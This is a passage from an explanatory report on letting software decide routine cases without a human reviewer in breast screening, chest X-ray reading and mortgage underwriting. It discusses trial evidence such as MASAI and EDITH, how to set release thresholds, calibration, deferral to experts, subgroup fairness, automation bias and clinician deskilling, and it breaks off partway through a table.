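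Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how the radiologists would spend the time. Radiologists also miss things. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a check of 25,104 X-rays that radiologists had already reported. Software compared the images with the reports, and radiologists confirmed 35 relevant findings that were missing from the reports, or about one for every 700 X-rays. Most were lung nodules. The true number is probably higher, since the check could find only what the software detected.

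The rates of one in 400 and one in 700 don't show that the radiologists were better, because the hospitals, patients and methods differed. More importantly, the radiologists did catch the 31 findings that the software missed in the silent trial. Letting the software report alone would add those misses to the ones that radiologists already make on the other X-rays. If the software and the radiologist both missed a tumour, the trial counted the X-ray as correctly cleared.

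Missing a cancer on an X-ray can delay its diagnosis for a long time. In LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in five English NHS trusts, patients waited a median of 38 days for a lung cancer diagnosis when both the software and the radiologist had judged their X-ray abnormal, and 177 days when both had judged it normal, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*. Some of the cancers in the X-rays judged normal were probably invisible, so no reader could have prevented those delays.

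In the LungIMPACT trial, radiologists still read the X-rays, and the software only moved suspicious ones to the front of the queue. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, reports that this made no significant difference to how soon patients learned they had cancer. The median was 44 days with the software and 46 without it, even though radiologists reported on the X-rays sooner with the software. A silent trial could not have shown this, because the delay was in the rest of the patient's care.

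### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on using fewer radiologists comes from a Swedish breast screening trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or reading supported by software. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the main result for all but 19 of the women.

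In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without the software.

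The researchers first checked that the new arrangement was not missing cancers. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but the result was enough to show that detection had not fallen. The table gives the results for the whole trial. The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the figures for cancers found at screening come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

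| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Dropping the second reading of every mammogram would have cut it by about half, so only one radiologist must have read the mammograms of most women in the AI group.

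The trial mainly tested whether this would lead to more interval cancers. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new arrangement as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% (a non-inferiority test). The AI group passed narrowly, since 1.18 is just below the limit of 1.20.

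Some reports overstated this result. ecancer, a cancer news site, wrote that AI-supported mammography reduces later breast cancer diagnoses by 12%. That figure comes from the ratio of 0.88, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The AI group had about 82 interval cancers against 93 in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues report these counts descriptively and do not claim that the software caused the difference.

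An 18% increase in interval cancers could also mean a much larger increase in avoidable misses, because many interval cancers are not visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and could see signs of cancer in only 31%. If the same share applied in Sweden, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the control group were visible at screening. An 18% rise would add about 17 cancers. If all of those were visible, the number of avoidable misses would have risen by more than half. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the trial would still have passed its test if it had.

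The AI group's higher sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening and only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have turned up at the next screen, and finding them earlier may help the women. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds would provide stronger evidence, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group next time if the software mostly found them early.

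In the MASAI trial, one radiologist instead of two read most women's mammograms, and that radiologist could see the software's score and marks. This combination did at least about as well as two radiologists. The trial does not show that one radiologist would do as well without the marks, so a screening programme that drops the second reader and leaves out the marks can't rely on its results.

At least one radiologist looked at every image in the trial, so it also doesn't show that software could read mammograms alone. The comparison of software versions gives some idea of what that radiologist may have contributed. The version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and lower scores to the other 12.9%. If nobody had read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, those cancers would have been missed at that screen. A newer version reduced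 the share to 6.5%, but this comes from a retrospective study. A programme could also have software clear only the lowest scores, which would miss fewer cancers but leave more mammograms for radiologists.

### The UK trial of software as second reader

In February 2025, the UK government announced EDITH, a trial of software in breast screening involving nearly 700,000 women. The Department of Health and Social Care said in *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025) that the software enables one specialist to do "safely and efficiently" what now takes two, although the trial is meant to test whether it does.

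ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's entry in a registry of clinical studies, puts the target at 660,000 women in about 30 centres. Each clinic day will use one of three arrangements, chosen at random:

- Two specialists read each mammogram, as they do now.
- One specialist reads it first, and software acts as the second reader.
- Software scores it first. One specialist reads it if the risk is low, and two read it if the risk is high.

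If the readers disagree, another specialist or a panel decides. At least one person will look at every image, so EDITH, like MASAI, will not test screening without radiologists. But the software has a more independent role in EDITH's second arrangement than in MASAI, because the specialist reads the mammogram first.

The researchers will consider finding one more cancer per 1,000 women worthwhile if no more than two extra women per 1,000 are recalled for tests. Each centre will use one of several approved programs, and a separate study will compare the programs on the same mammograms. This should help hospitals judge whether the Swedish results depend on one product.

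EDITH has been delayed. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* said testing was due to start in April 2025, but in November 2025 the registry listed the trial as not yet recruiting, with the first women due to enrol on 1 May 2026 and the last in November 2028. The main analysis will come before the researchers know how many interval cancers there were. Women in England wait three years between screens, longer than most women in Sweden, which gives a missed cancer more time to grow. The interval cancers will therefore matter at least as much as the first results.

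### The argument over chest X-rays

Radiologists disagree about whether any of this justifies letting software report chest X-rays alone. At the RSNA's annual meeting in December 2025, Saurabh Jha argued for it and Warren Gefter argued against it. Both are chest radiologists at the University of Pennsylvania.

In *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, Carey reports Jha's argument that doctors now use most chest X-rays to follow patients with a known illness or to check that a tube is in the right place, rather than to make a diagnosis. For bedside X-rays, Jha would have the software report only on tubes and lines, changes in how much air the lungs hold, and whether a lung has collapsed. He compared this to a white blood cell count, which no pathologist confirms by hand. Klenske, writing for the RSNA's daily bulletin, also reports Jha's argument that there is little point in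 buying software to save time if a radiologist has to check every image. Jha also noted that some studies found radiologists performed worse with AI than without it.

The comparison with blood counts is useful, but it supports Jha less strongly than he suggests. Laboratories release many counts automatically but hold the doubtful ones, and at Siriraj Hospital the rules held most haematology results for a person to review. Checking a tube may not be simple either. In the 2024 Danish study, one of the software's critical misses at its least cautious setting was a catheter that had possibly entered the wrong vein, though the radiologist had also reported the X-ray as unremarkable. A radiologist checking a tube may also spot a lung nodule.

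Gefter called fully autonomous reading "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future". He cited programs that described an artificial hip on a chest X-ray or referred to earlier scans that did not exist. He also argued that a hospital would need constant, immediate warning if the software became less accurate, and that there is no reliable way to provide this yet. He would rather have software draft reports for radiologists, since people and programs tend to make different mistakes.

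Many of these failures belong to generative models, which write a whole report in prose. Amy Hong of Stanford, who judged the debate, compared four such models and found unsupported statements in 5% to 55% of their reports, according to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*. General-purpose chatbots also make confident mistakes. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a 2026 test of 16 models on 200 radiology cases. The best came close to the radiologists in accuracy, but all scored lower once the test penalised confident mistakes. The programs in the Danish and NHS studies only sort X-rays into normal and abnormal, so they can miss a tumour but can't describe something that isn't there, such as an artificial hip.

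Gefter accepts some narrow uses, including picking out normal X-rays and screening for tuberculosis in places with few radiologists. He and Jha are therefore closer than they seemed in the debate. Both would let software handle some X-rays alone, and they differ mainly over how many kinds are simple enough. In an informal poll of the bulletin's readers, 68.4% sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha, though this is better evidence about opinion in the profession than about the software.

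In April 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said that the hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if regulators allowed it, and that AI was already better than people at spotting breast cancer (Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026)). He gave the example of breast screening in which a radiologist would see only the mammograms that the software flagged. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that reading by AI alone would immediately harm and kill patients (Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI*).

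Katz's plan would remove the one radiologist who read the low-scoring mammograms in Sweden, a change that MASAI did not test. No trial supports Suhail's certainty either. To find out, a hospital could start with a silent trial, counting the cancers its radiologists find in mammograms the software would have cleared.

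## Choosing which cases a person still sees

A silent trial shows a hospital how many cancers its radiologists found in images that the software would have cleared. This is the number the hospital most needs to set a release threshold. The total number of cancers in those images is less useful, because the radiologists would have missed some of them too.

### Errors that a reviewer would have caught

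The number of extra misses from removing the reviewer is:

extra misses = N × p × (1 − s) × h

N is the number of cases, p is the prevalence of the problem, s is the software's sensitivity, and h is the chance that the reviewer would have caught an error the software releases.

Suppose 100,000 women have mammograms and 600 of them have cancer, including some with tumours that no radiologist would notice. The software clears 60,000 mammograms and has a sensitivity of 98%, so 12 of the women it clears have cancer. If a radiologist would have caught a third of those cancers, the hospital misses 4 more cancers by removing the radiologist. At one reading per mammogram, it saves 15,000 readings for each additional cancer missed.

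| Sensitivity (s) | Cancers released | Extra misses if h is 1/3 | If h is 2/3 | If h is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 98% | 12 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 95% | 30 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 90% | 60 | 20 | 40 | 60 |

Halving the software's misses helps exactly as much as halving h. But a small drop in sensitivity can add more misses than a large rise in h. If h were 1 instead of a third, the 4 extra misses would become 12. If sensitivity were 90% instead of 98%, they would become 20.

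Estimates of h vary widely. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran an open-source program called Mirai on 114,229 old mammograms from San Francisco. At a threshold that cleared 75% of them, the cleared mammograms included 223 cancers. Radiologists had caught 141 of these, so h was 63%. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial program on Norwegian images. When it cleared 70% of them, the cleared images included 732 cancers. Radiologists had caught 107 of these, so h was 15%.

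The studies covered different programs and also counted cancers differently. The Norwegian study included cancers diagnosed up to two years after a clear screen, while the American one stopped at one year. A longer follow-up lowers h because it adds tumours that were invisible or did not exist on the day of the mammogram.

It also lowers the measured sensitivity, so the sensitivity and h used in the formula must come from the same count. Measured against all the Norwegian cancers, the program's sensitivity was 90.6% and h was 15%, which gives 107 extra misses. Measured against only the cancers that radiologists had found, the sensitivity was 98.2% and h was 100% by definition, which also gives 107. Combining the 98.2% with the 15% would give about 16, a serious underestimate.

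### Setting the threshold

Moving the threshold changes both the number of cases cleared and the number of misses. Hovda and colleagues report results at four thresholds. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Share of examinations cleared | Released cancers that radiologists had found | Released interval cancers | h | Further examinations cleared per further extra miss |
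|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 342 | 6% | 24,200 |
| 70% | 107 | 625 | 15% | 2,400 |
| 80% | 200 | 838 | 19% | 1,100 |
| 90% | 423 | 1,116 | 27% | 460 |

At the 90% threshold, the programme would clear an average of about 2,160 examinations for each extra missed cancer. The step from 80% to 90% is much worse than that average, because it would release another 223 cancers that radiologists had found, one for every 460 additional examinations cleared. A screening programme should therefore decide how many examinations it wants to save for each missed cancer, and stop loosening the threshold when the next step would save fewer.

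Researchers who set a threshold with a standard statistical method can make this choice without anyone noticing. Bernstein and colleagues found their 75% threshold with Youden's J, which picks the score with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. In their data, one percentage point of sensitivity equaled about 9 cancers, and one point of specificity about 1,130 healthy women. Youden's J weights the points equally, so using it means accepting one more released cancer for every 131 healthy women cleared. They do not recommend this or any other threshold.

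Bernstein and colleagues' alternative is to look for a threshold that adds no misses overall. Radiologists might do better on the remaining mammograms, since they would have fewer to read and more of them would contain cancer. At a stricter threshold, the program cleared 36% of mammograms and missed 30 cancers that radiologists had caught. Radiologists had missed 129 cancers in the mammograms it did not clear. If they caught 30% of those, the 39 extra cancers would more than make up for the 30 lost. If they caught only 10%, there would be about 17 extra misses. Bernstein and colleagues chose 30% only as an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure.

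Clearing mammograms also spares some healthy women a recall for more tests. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* that this benefit is hard to weigh in studies of old images. In these studies, the software can only cancel recalls that radiologists made, so sensitivity cannot rise and specificity cannot fall. To weigh the two, Fan and colleagues, most of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, count finding one woman with cancer as worth 162 correct all-clears. The figure comes from American screening data and rests on the assumption that experienced radiologists already strike the right balance.

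In one American study that Fan and colleagues re-analysed, sensitivity fell from 90.6% to 90.1% and specificity rose from 93.5% to 94.2%. For every 100,000 women, about 3.5 fewer cancers were found and there were 695 fewer false alarms. If one missed cancer counts as much as 162 false alarms, the missed cancers are equivalent to 567 false alarms, which is fewer than the 695 avoided. By that measure the software does slightly better, though Fan and colleagues could not show a statistically significant improvement. Bernstein and colleagues object that a value like 162 is hard to justify. But any threshold implies such a value, and stating it at least lets people debate it.

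### Borrowers refused by mistake

In lending, the error a reviewer might correct is often a refusal. US lenders refused more than 526,000 home-purchase applications in 2024, about one in six (Garcia and Garriga, 2026, *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*). The refusal rate for FHA loans was 22.0% in 2025 (Bhatia, 2026, *Denial Rates on Government-Insured Mortgages Steady in 2025*).

Suppose a lender lets software refuse applicants without a review. Of 100,000 applicants, 90,000 would repay. The software refuses 16,000 people, including 9,000 who would have repaid, so it passes 90% of the good borrowers. If an underwriter would have approved a fifth of those 9,000, the formula gives:

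100,000 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) × 0.2 = 1,800 good borrowers lost

The lender saves 16,000 reviews, or about nine for each good borrower it loses, compared with 15,000 readings for each missed cancer in the screening example. Apart from the refusal rate, these numbers are invented, but the gap is so large that more accurate numbers would probably not close it. Most mortgage applicants are good borrowers, whereas very few women at a screening have cancer, so mistakes are far more common among refusals than among cleared mammograms.

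The two costs are not directly comparable, because underwriting a file takes much longer than reading a mammogram and a refused borrower can try another lender. An underwriter would also approve some applicants who later default. Because of selective labels, a lender can't work out s from its own records. But it can have underwriters review a random sample of the software's refusals, lend to the applicants they approve, and see how many repay.

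### Ways of dividing the cases

Clearing only the cases that look most clearly normal saves the most work in screening, where nearly everyone is healthy. The share of cancers missed depends heavily on the software. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of three-dimensional mammograms in which clearing about 70% would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In Hovda and colleagues' study the figure was 1.8%. Fan and colleagues cite an older Norwegian study of another program, in which clearing 70% would have cut the cancers found from 6.1 to 5.3 per 1,000 women, a loss of about 13%.

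Replacing the second of two readers is safer because a radiologist still sees every image. An extra cancer is missed only if the software and the remaining radiologist both overlook one that the second radiologist would have caught. This does happen. Of the 107 cancers in the Norwegian images that the software would have cleared, 40 had looked normal to one radiologist and only slightly suspicious to the other. This approach also saves less work, and the saving can't reach half if people still have to settle disagreements. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, a study of 306,839 British mammograms, estimates the saving at 38% to 44% of the reading work.

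A lender can let automated approvals go through and send every refusal to an underwriter. HUD requires an underwriter's review when the FHA's scorecard does not accept an applicant. Underwriters can then catch mistaken refusals that would otherwise stay hidden, though the lender still has to check the documents on approved loans.

Finally, software can decide the cases at both ends of its scale and refer those in the middle to people. The Norwegian program uses one score to pick out normal images and another for suspicious ones. When it classes 70% as normal and 3% as suspicious, radiologists read the remaining 27% without a verdict from the software. The suspicious 3% included 344 interval cancers, more than three times the 107 cancers missed among the images classed as normal. But a flag helps only if radiologists act on it. In 60 of the 344 cases, one radiologist had already noticed something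 slightly suspicious, yet the screening programme did not recall 52 of those women.

### What a confidence score can tell you

Using the software's confidence score to decide which cases to refer to a person works only if the score is reliable. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Of the mammograms it gives a 2% chance of cancer, about 2% should turn out to show cancer.

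A calibrated model can still be useless for choosing which cases a person should see. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that calibration depends on how finely the model divides up the cases. If 0.6% of women have cancer, a program that gives every woman a risk of 0.6% is perfectly calibrated on average, but it doesn't help decide whose mammogram to read.

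For a release threshold, the order of the scores matters more than their calibration. A model that is right 90% of the time could release exactly those cases without review and refer the 10% it gets wrong to a person, but real models give high confidence scores to some of their mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that the usual recalibration methods do little about this, because they stretch or compress the scores and rarely change their order. A hospital that clears the lowest-scoring 60% of mammograms would clear the same ones after recalibrating. Recalibration does matter if the threshold is a fixed probability, for example if the hospital refers anyone whose estimated risk is above 0.1%.

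A model's confidence is least reliable on kinds of case missing from its training data. Developers can correct its mistakes only on the images they have, so its score for an unfamiliar kind of image depends on which familiar images the new one happens to resemble. A tumour of an unusual type can end up among the images the model most confidently scores as normal. Rabanser and Papernot treat changes in the data as a separate source of error that needs its own remedy.

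Software can also be overconfident about kinds of cases it has seen. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that a model was more likely to miss architectural distortion, in which breast tissue is pulled out of its normal pattern, even after allowing for race, age and breast density. In the Norwegian study, 35% of the invasive cancers that radiologists found but the software would have cleared appeared as an asymmetry between the breasts, compared with 14% of the invasive cancers found at screening that the software flagged.

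A hospital can send certain kinds of case to a radiologist whatever their score. For example, a radiologist could read images from a new scanner until the hospital has tested the software on enough of them. Some cases also fall outside what the software can assess. The Norwegian program could process only examinations with exactly four images, and Desktop Underwriter has a separate category for loans it can't assess. The threshold may also need to differ between machines, since the Norwegian program separated cancers from normal examinations somewhat better on Siemens equipment than on GE.

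### Learning when to defer

A low confidence score shows that software may be wrong, but not that a person would do better. Research on "learning to defer" tries to predict both. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes that, unlike a simple confidence threshold, this approach usually models the human expert's performance explicitly. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best rule is to refer a case when:

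chance that the person is right > chance that the software is right

Suppose the software has a 70% chance of being right about a blurred X-ray and a radiologist has a 60% chance. On a sharper X-ray with a faint nodule, the software has a 90% chance and the radiologist 97%. With a confidence threshold of 80%, the hospital would refer the blurred X-ray to the radiologist instead of the sharper one, even though the radiologist is more accurate than the software only on the sharper one. When radiologists are short of time, the hospital should give priority to the X-rays where they have the biggest advantage over the software.

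Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a program choosing whether a person or an automated system decides each case has to identify precisely the cases where the person has an advantage, and that this gets harder as the person's expertise becomes more detailed. If the program could learn everything the expert knows, there would be little need for the expert to review cases.

Software can't identify the cases a person would decide better when the person's advantage comes from information the software lacks. For example, a group of mortgage applicants may have files that look identical to the software, although half of them have a letter explaining an old missed payment. The software is right about 85% of the applicants, with or without a letter. An underwriter is right about 95% of those with a letter and 65% of those without, an average of 80%. The software's best available rule is to decide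 every case itself, because 85% is better than 80%. If it could identify the applicants with letters, it could refer them to the underwriter, and 90% of the decisions would be right.

This is a serious limitation, because such information is one of the main reasons to keep an underwriter. A lender could reduce the problem by asking every applicant whether anything on the credit report needs explaining, and recording the answer where the software can use it. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) propose something similar in *To Ask or Not to Ask*. Their system decides when to ask an expert for more information and feeds the answer into a second model, so the expert contributes knowledge without having to make the whole decision.

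Nalisnick and colleagues' result on referral is mathematical, and Pugnana and colleagues tested their system on synthetic and real expert data, not in a working hospital or bank. A lender would also find it harder than a screening programme to collect the training data. To predict when underwriters are right, the lender needs many of their past decisions along with the correct answers, but it doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid (the problem of selective labels).

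### Who gets referred

A threshold that works well on average can work badly for a particular group. Suppose that 60 of the 600 women with cancer in the screening example belong to a minority, and that 4 of the 12 released cancers are theirs. The software's sensitivity would then be 93.3% for the minority and 98.5% for everyone else.

The hospital would struggle to confirm this, because with only 60 cancers, the true sensitivity for the minority could be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. Real studies have the same problem. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found no notable differences between groups, but women from the most deprived areas and women of mixed ethnicity had too few cancers to rule out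 a meaningful drop in sensitivity. The larger British study of 306,839 mammograms is more reassuring, since software passed its tests in every group by age, breast density and ethnicity.

Referring more of the doubtful cases to a person can widen the gaps in accuracy between groups, according to research cited in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025). It can even make the decisions left to the software less accurate for a group that already had the worst results. This can happen when a model gives wrong answers about a group with high confidence, because a stricter threshold then removes low-confidence correct answers and keeps high-confidence mistakes. Checking only broad categories can hide the problem, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that confidence-based referral falls unevenly on small subgroups.

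A screening programme could set a lower threshold for human review for a group whose cancers the software tends to miss, so that radiologists read more of their mammograms. Mortgage lenders have less freedom because the government-backed underwriting systems can't use race, or stand-ins for it such as postcode. A lender would have to use something else, such as a short credit history, to choose which applications to refer to a person.

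Sending refusals to an underwriter already affects some groups more than others. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* estimates that if lenders had always followed the software in 2018 and 2019, the refusal rate for Black applicants would still have been about 9 percentage points higher than for White applicants. Black applicants therefore depend more on the underwriter's review. Bhutta and colleagues also found that lenders were slightly more likely to overrule the software in favour of White applicants than of comparable minority applicants, though risk factors missing from the data may explain some of this.

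Garcia and Garriga report an unexplained gap of 7.8 points between Black and White applicants, compared with the 2 points Bhutta and colleagues found. Garcia and Garriga used public records, which leave out credit scores, so their figure probably overstates how differently lenders treat similar applicants.

Referral also takes time, and a home seller may not wait several weeks for an underwriter. *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* (Meehan and Park, 2025) separates four ways an application can fail: the borrower never completes it, the borrower withdraws it, the lender refuses it, or the borrower turns down an approved loan. A lender that counts only refusals will miss applicants who gave up while waiting. It should compare groups by how often they are referred, how long their reviews take and how many applicants withdraw before the review ends.

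## Keeping the remaining reviewers able to catch errors

Referring a case to a person helps only if that person notices the software's errors. When researchers deliberately gave experts wrong advice, many of the experts followed it.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency of a reviewer to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead them to correct it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results of a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image, the radiologists saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The researchers made the first 10 ratings correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

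| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the software's suggestion was wrong. The radiologists also gave the wrong rating about a fifth of the time when the suggestion was right, so they were not simply copying it. The experiment can't show how often wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in a clinic, where software should be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. Better software could also make radiologists trust it more, and so make them less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

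*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how false alarms affected nine readers, who looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. Their result is encouraging, but 30 readings is a small sample, and a false alarm is easier to check than a false all-clear because the reader knows where to look.

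### Loan officers and the scores they can override

People who choose between applicants often have the opposite problem of ignoring good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a loan or a job and chose one applicant from each pair. Some had no AI advice, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

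The professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one, although the researchers had told them how each worked. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always agreeing. Yet they slightly favoured women when they had no AI, and favoured men when they used the discriminatory one. They were choosing between strangers for a few euros, so a bank's own staff might behave differently.

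Evidence from real loans is more favourable to human review. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese small-business lender that let software make every decision from 2021 to mid-2023 and then brought loan officers back. An officer now sees the software's recommendation, talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, and decides. The researchers compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the same loans would have earned on the software's terms. On average the officers increased profit, mainly by changing loan sizes.

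The officers added more when their notes contained information that is hard to put in a form, such as whether the family would help or why the applicant was involved in a lawsuit, and less when the applicant came from the officer's home town. The study covers only approved loans, so it can't show whether the officers were right about the applicants they refused.

A randomised experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta avoids some of these problems. It involved 428 lenders that relied heavily on a machine-generated credit model, and it gave some of them more freedom to adjust the model's output. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, credit risk fell more among the lenders with that freedom. The lenders in the experiment extended trade credit, which lets a customer pay for goods later, so the result may not apply to mortgages.

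### Errors that rarely appear

People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare. After hundreds of normal mammograms, a radiologist expects the next one to be normal and may stop searching sooner or dismiss a faint sign.

Experiments are hard to apply to screening when cancer is much more common in the test set than in practice. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how radiologists are affected when cancer is common, using equal numbers of mammograms from women with cancer and from healthy women. In ordinary screening, more than 99 in 100 women are healthy. A radiologist who finds most of the cancers in such a test set may find a smaller share of them at work.

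### Skill after the software arrives

A reviewer who uses software every day may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. Because of a trial, they used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations on the days without AI with those from the three months before it was introduced.

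The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed the same, though there were too few to rule out a sizeable change.

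The study was observational, so something other than the software could have caused the fall. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left the doctors rushed or tired. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

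Another of their results fits the workload explanation. With the software switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. Since trials usually find that such software raises detection, something may have lowered detection whether or not the software was on. But the difference is not statistically significant after adjustment, and relying on the software could also have made the doctors search less carefully while it was on. In a reply to critics, Budzyń and two co-authors call the study "hypothesis-generating".

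A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| Share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
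|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's figure of 0.69 is below that range, so a lasting loss that large looks unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths. The evidence on inexperienced doctors is weaker, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase and all seven had gained up to two years of practice by then.

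Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the decline may come from a habit that fades after doctors stop using the software. A hospital would still need to worry about such a habit, because the software could fail while its doctors were using it regularly.

In both countries, though, the doctors still examined every patient themselves. Autoverification and autonomous reading remove the routine cases altogether, and a reviewer who no longer sees normal results might lose more skill. Trainees might never develop it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of randomised trials, found that none had tested the trainees without AI afterwards.

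### What changes when the easy cases go

Deference, rarity and loss of skill affect one another once software removes the easy cases. The table divides the mammograms from the earlier screening example, where the software had a sensitivity of 98%.

| Mammograms | Number | Cancers | How common cancer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 600 | 1 in 167 |
| Referred to a radiologist | 40,000 | 588 | 1 in 68 |
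| Cleared by software | 60,000 | 12 | 1 in 5,000 |

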